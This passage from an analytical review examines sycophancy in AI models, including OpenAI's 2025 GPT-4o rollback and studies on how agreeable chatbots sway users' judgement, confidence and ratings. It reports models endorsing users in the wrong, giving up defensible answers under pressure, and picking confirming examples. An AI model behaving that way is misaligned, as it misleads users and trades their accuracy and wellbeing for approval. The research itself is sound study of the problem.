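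It is unclear how much the thumbs signal contributed, because several things changed at once and neither post reports a version trained without the new signal. OpenAI says only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and so probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) makes the more general claim in its title. Experiments by Wen, Williams and their colleagues make OpenAI's explanation plausible, since they show that approval alone can push a model in this direction.

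### What OpenAI said it would change

In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. It said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, use training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and let users choose among several default personalities. The second post, three days later, dealt mainly with the release process. OpenAI would now let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It would also add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes offer new models to volunteers first. OpenAI did not promise in either post to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

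OpenAI also wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". Goal inference also aims to interpret feedback correctly, but OpenAI's remedy relies on testers and staff to do this, and OpenAI does not mention a model of how users judge.

Optimising for long-term satisfaction uses a longer horizon in Carroll and colleagues' sense. It would penalise flattery that users soon tire of, like the clickbait in their example, but reward flattery that leaves users lastingly more pleased with the assistant. Its value therefore depends on how people respond to an agreeable assistant over time.

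### How agreeable deployed assistants are

Agreeableness persisted after the rollback, and it is not limited to OpenAI's models. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) compared 11 models from several developers with people who had answered the same requests for advice. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the user in 51% of disputes where members of a Reddit forum had agreed the user was in the wrong.

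Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions. On three sets of questions, it gave the answer that matched the user's stated view 72–80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the model's final accuracy was 60%, compared with 82% when a system prompt told it to put accuracy first. That prompt made no real difference on neutral questions, so the lower accuracy came from the model giving up answers it could have defended.

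These measurements describe finished models, so they cannot show how much of the agreement comes from users' ratings, paid annotators or the text used in pretraining.

### Whether a conversation changes the rater

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of agreeable replies compared with critical ones, on seven-point scales.

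| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply | Intention to return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

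People trusted a reply less when the researchers said an AI had written it, but the reply affected their judgement just as much. In their letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

Anyone who pressed thumbs-up at the end of the live chat would therefore have been judging in a different state of mind than if they had talked to a critical chatbot. Training on such ratings would maximise what Carroll and colleagues call final reward. The experiments do not show whether people rated the agreeable replies highly because they enjoyed them or because the replies had convinced them. A belief model could handle the second case if it had a reliable account of who was in the wrong, but in a private quarrel the developer usually hears only one side.

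Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because people often read their "neutral" replies as support, so part of the gap may come from critical replies making people doubt themselves. In a preprint about political topics, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied 3,285 people and found that agreeable chatbots made views more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones made them less so. The change in views came from one-sided facts, and the enjoyment came from validation. People also considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, so asking raters to mark bias would not have corrected their ratings. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the same study found no effect from standard models without special instructions.

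### Confidence without progress

An assistant can mislead someone by choosing which true examples to show. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) explain why this would mislead even a perfectly rational user.

Suppose a user is trying to find a rule about three numbers up to 20. The user guesses "even numbers rising by 2", which fits 8 possible triples. The true rule is "any three even numbers", which fits 1,000. The chatbot shows 8-10-12 because it fits the guess. If the user assumes that the chatbot picked at random from all the triples that obey the rule, this example multiplies the odds in favour of the guess by 1,000 / 8 = 125. A triple actually picked at random would almost certainly have ruled out the guess.

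Batista and Griffiths ran a game of this kind with 557 people and GPT-5.1. Everyone started from 2-4-6 and made three guesses, rating their confidence in each from 0 to 100.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
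| No instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot had much the same effect without instructions as when it was told to confirm people's guesses. The task was abstract, though, and the stakes were low. Before the final confidence rating, 16% of people dropped out when the examples were random, compared with 2% when the examples fitted their guess. Batista and Griffiths did not ask people to rate the chatbot, but people who finish more confident than they started have little reason to complain about it.

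Conlon and Schwardmann found a more reassuring result with 1,500 people and 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then chatted with an AI before deciding. The ordinary AI was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. But chatting with it still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, and it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. A version prompted to be more sycophantic removed much of this benefit, but it did not push people further apart than no conversation did. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom predicted that the ordinary AI would push people apart.

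The two results are compatible. In the number game, the chatbot's examples were the only new information, so nothing offset the harm from its biased choice of examples. An investment adviser also supplies facts and considerations that the person had missed, which can outweigh its bias. Whether a conversation leaves a rater better or worse informed probably depends on how much it adds besides agreement.

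### Whether users reward agreement

Cheng and colleagues gave each participant either agreement or criticism, and measured the preference for agreement as the difference between the two groups' ratings. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On five-point scales, people rated the version that put accuracy first 0.78 lower on respect, 0.64 lower on satisfaction and 0.52 lower on trust than the standard version, which had no special instructions. Two deliberately sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the standard version. All four versions changed people's opinions about equally often, in roughly 37% of discussions. The accuracy-first version more often left people less sure of their view (14% of discussions, against 4%), although the evidence for a difference across all four versions was borderline.

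Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that current models may already be near the level of validation that users like best. If so, training on user ratings would give a developer little reason to make an assistant more flattering, but it would work against making it more critical. Naveed and Fain's prompt changed tone along with agreement, so disagreeing more warmly might reduce approval less. They also measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so their study does not show that anyone preferred a wrong answer to a right one.

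What people say they want can differ from what they choose. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, asked 228 people what they would want when seeking advice. They valued emotional support and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI. But when another 500 people tried unlabelled agreeable, neutral and challenging AIs, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. A goal-inference model would need a rule for weighing the survey answers against the choices, and the study does not provide one.

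### Changes over weeks and months

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial in which 1,364 people either discussed personal matters every other day with an agreeable, neutral or challenging AI, or had no AI. Throughout the trial, people with the agreeable AI found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than the other AI groups did. Their sense that the AI understood them started higher than in the neutral group and grew faster. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask the AI for advice as to ask close friends and family.

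They were also less satisfied with their real-life social contacts than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory. The agreeable AI had no detectable effect on how much time people spent with others or on their intellectual humility. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one agreeable conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more. This seems at odds with Cheng and colleagues' results, although they compared agreement with criticism, not neutrality.

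The trial gives reason for caution about OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction. Satisfaction ratings collected over three weeks would still have favoured the agreeable AI. The downside appeared only when participants were asked about their lives apart from the AI, which thumbs ratings don't cover.

Ratings and usage can also diverge. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment in which an AI that sought a relationship with the user improved people's mood during conversations by 2.5 percentage points more than one that avoided relationships. It did not improve their longer-term wellbeing. The AI's appeal faded while people's attachment to it persisted, so a developer who trained on enjoyment would get a different signal from one who trained on return visits.

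### What outside researchers would need

Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which researchers chose which assistant each participant used. Studies of ordinary use cover longer periods but have difficulty establishing cause. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, then 439 of them again about a year later. It links sustained companionship use to less contact with people and, through that, to lower wellbeing. The researchers adjusted for the 63% who did not return, but lonelier people may have been more likely to choose companions in the first place. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite an analysis that found high rates of sycophantic messages in the chat logs of people who had suffered psychological harm. Because it includes only people who were harmed, it cannot show how often such messages lead to harm.

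Neither of OpenAI's posts gives the weight of the thumbs signal, the number of people in the A/B test, or users' ratings before and after the change. They also don't describe which users press the buttons, so outsiders can't tell whether a small group with unusual tastes, like the gameable users in Williams and colleagues' simulation, had much influence. Only the Character.AI researchers can access their data, and their survey follows people through a year of use, not through a particular model update.

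The April 2025 episode made such a comparison possible. Many people must have used the old model, the new one for a few days, and then the old one again. If they rated the old model lower after the rollback than they had two weeks earlier, the update had probably changed what they expected from an assistant. A few days may be too short to change anyone much, and the publicity around the rollback would make the result harder to interpret. OpenAI is well placed to make this comparison for individual users, but neither post mentions one.
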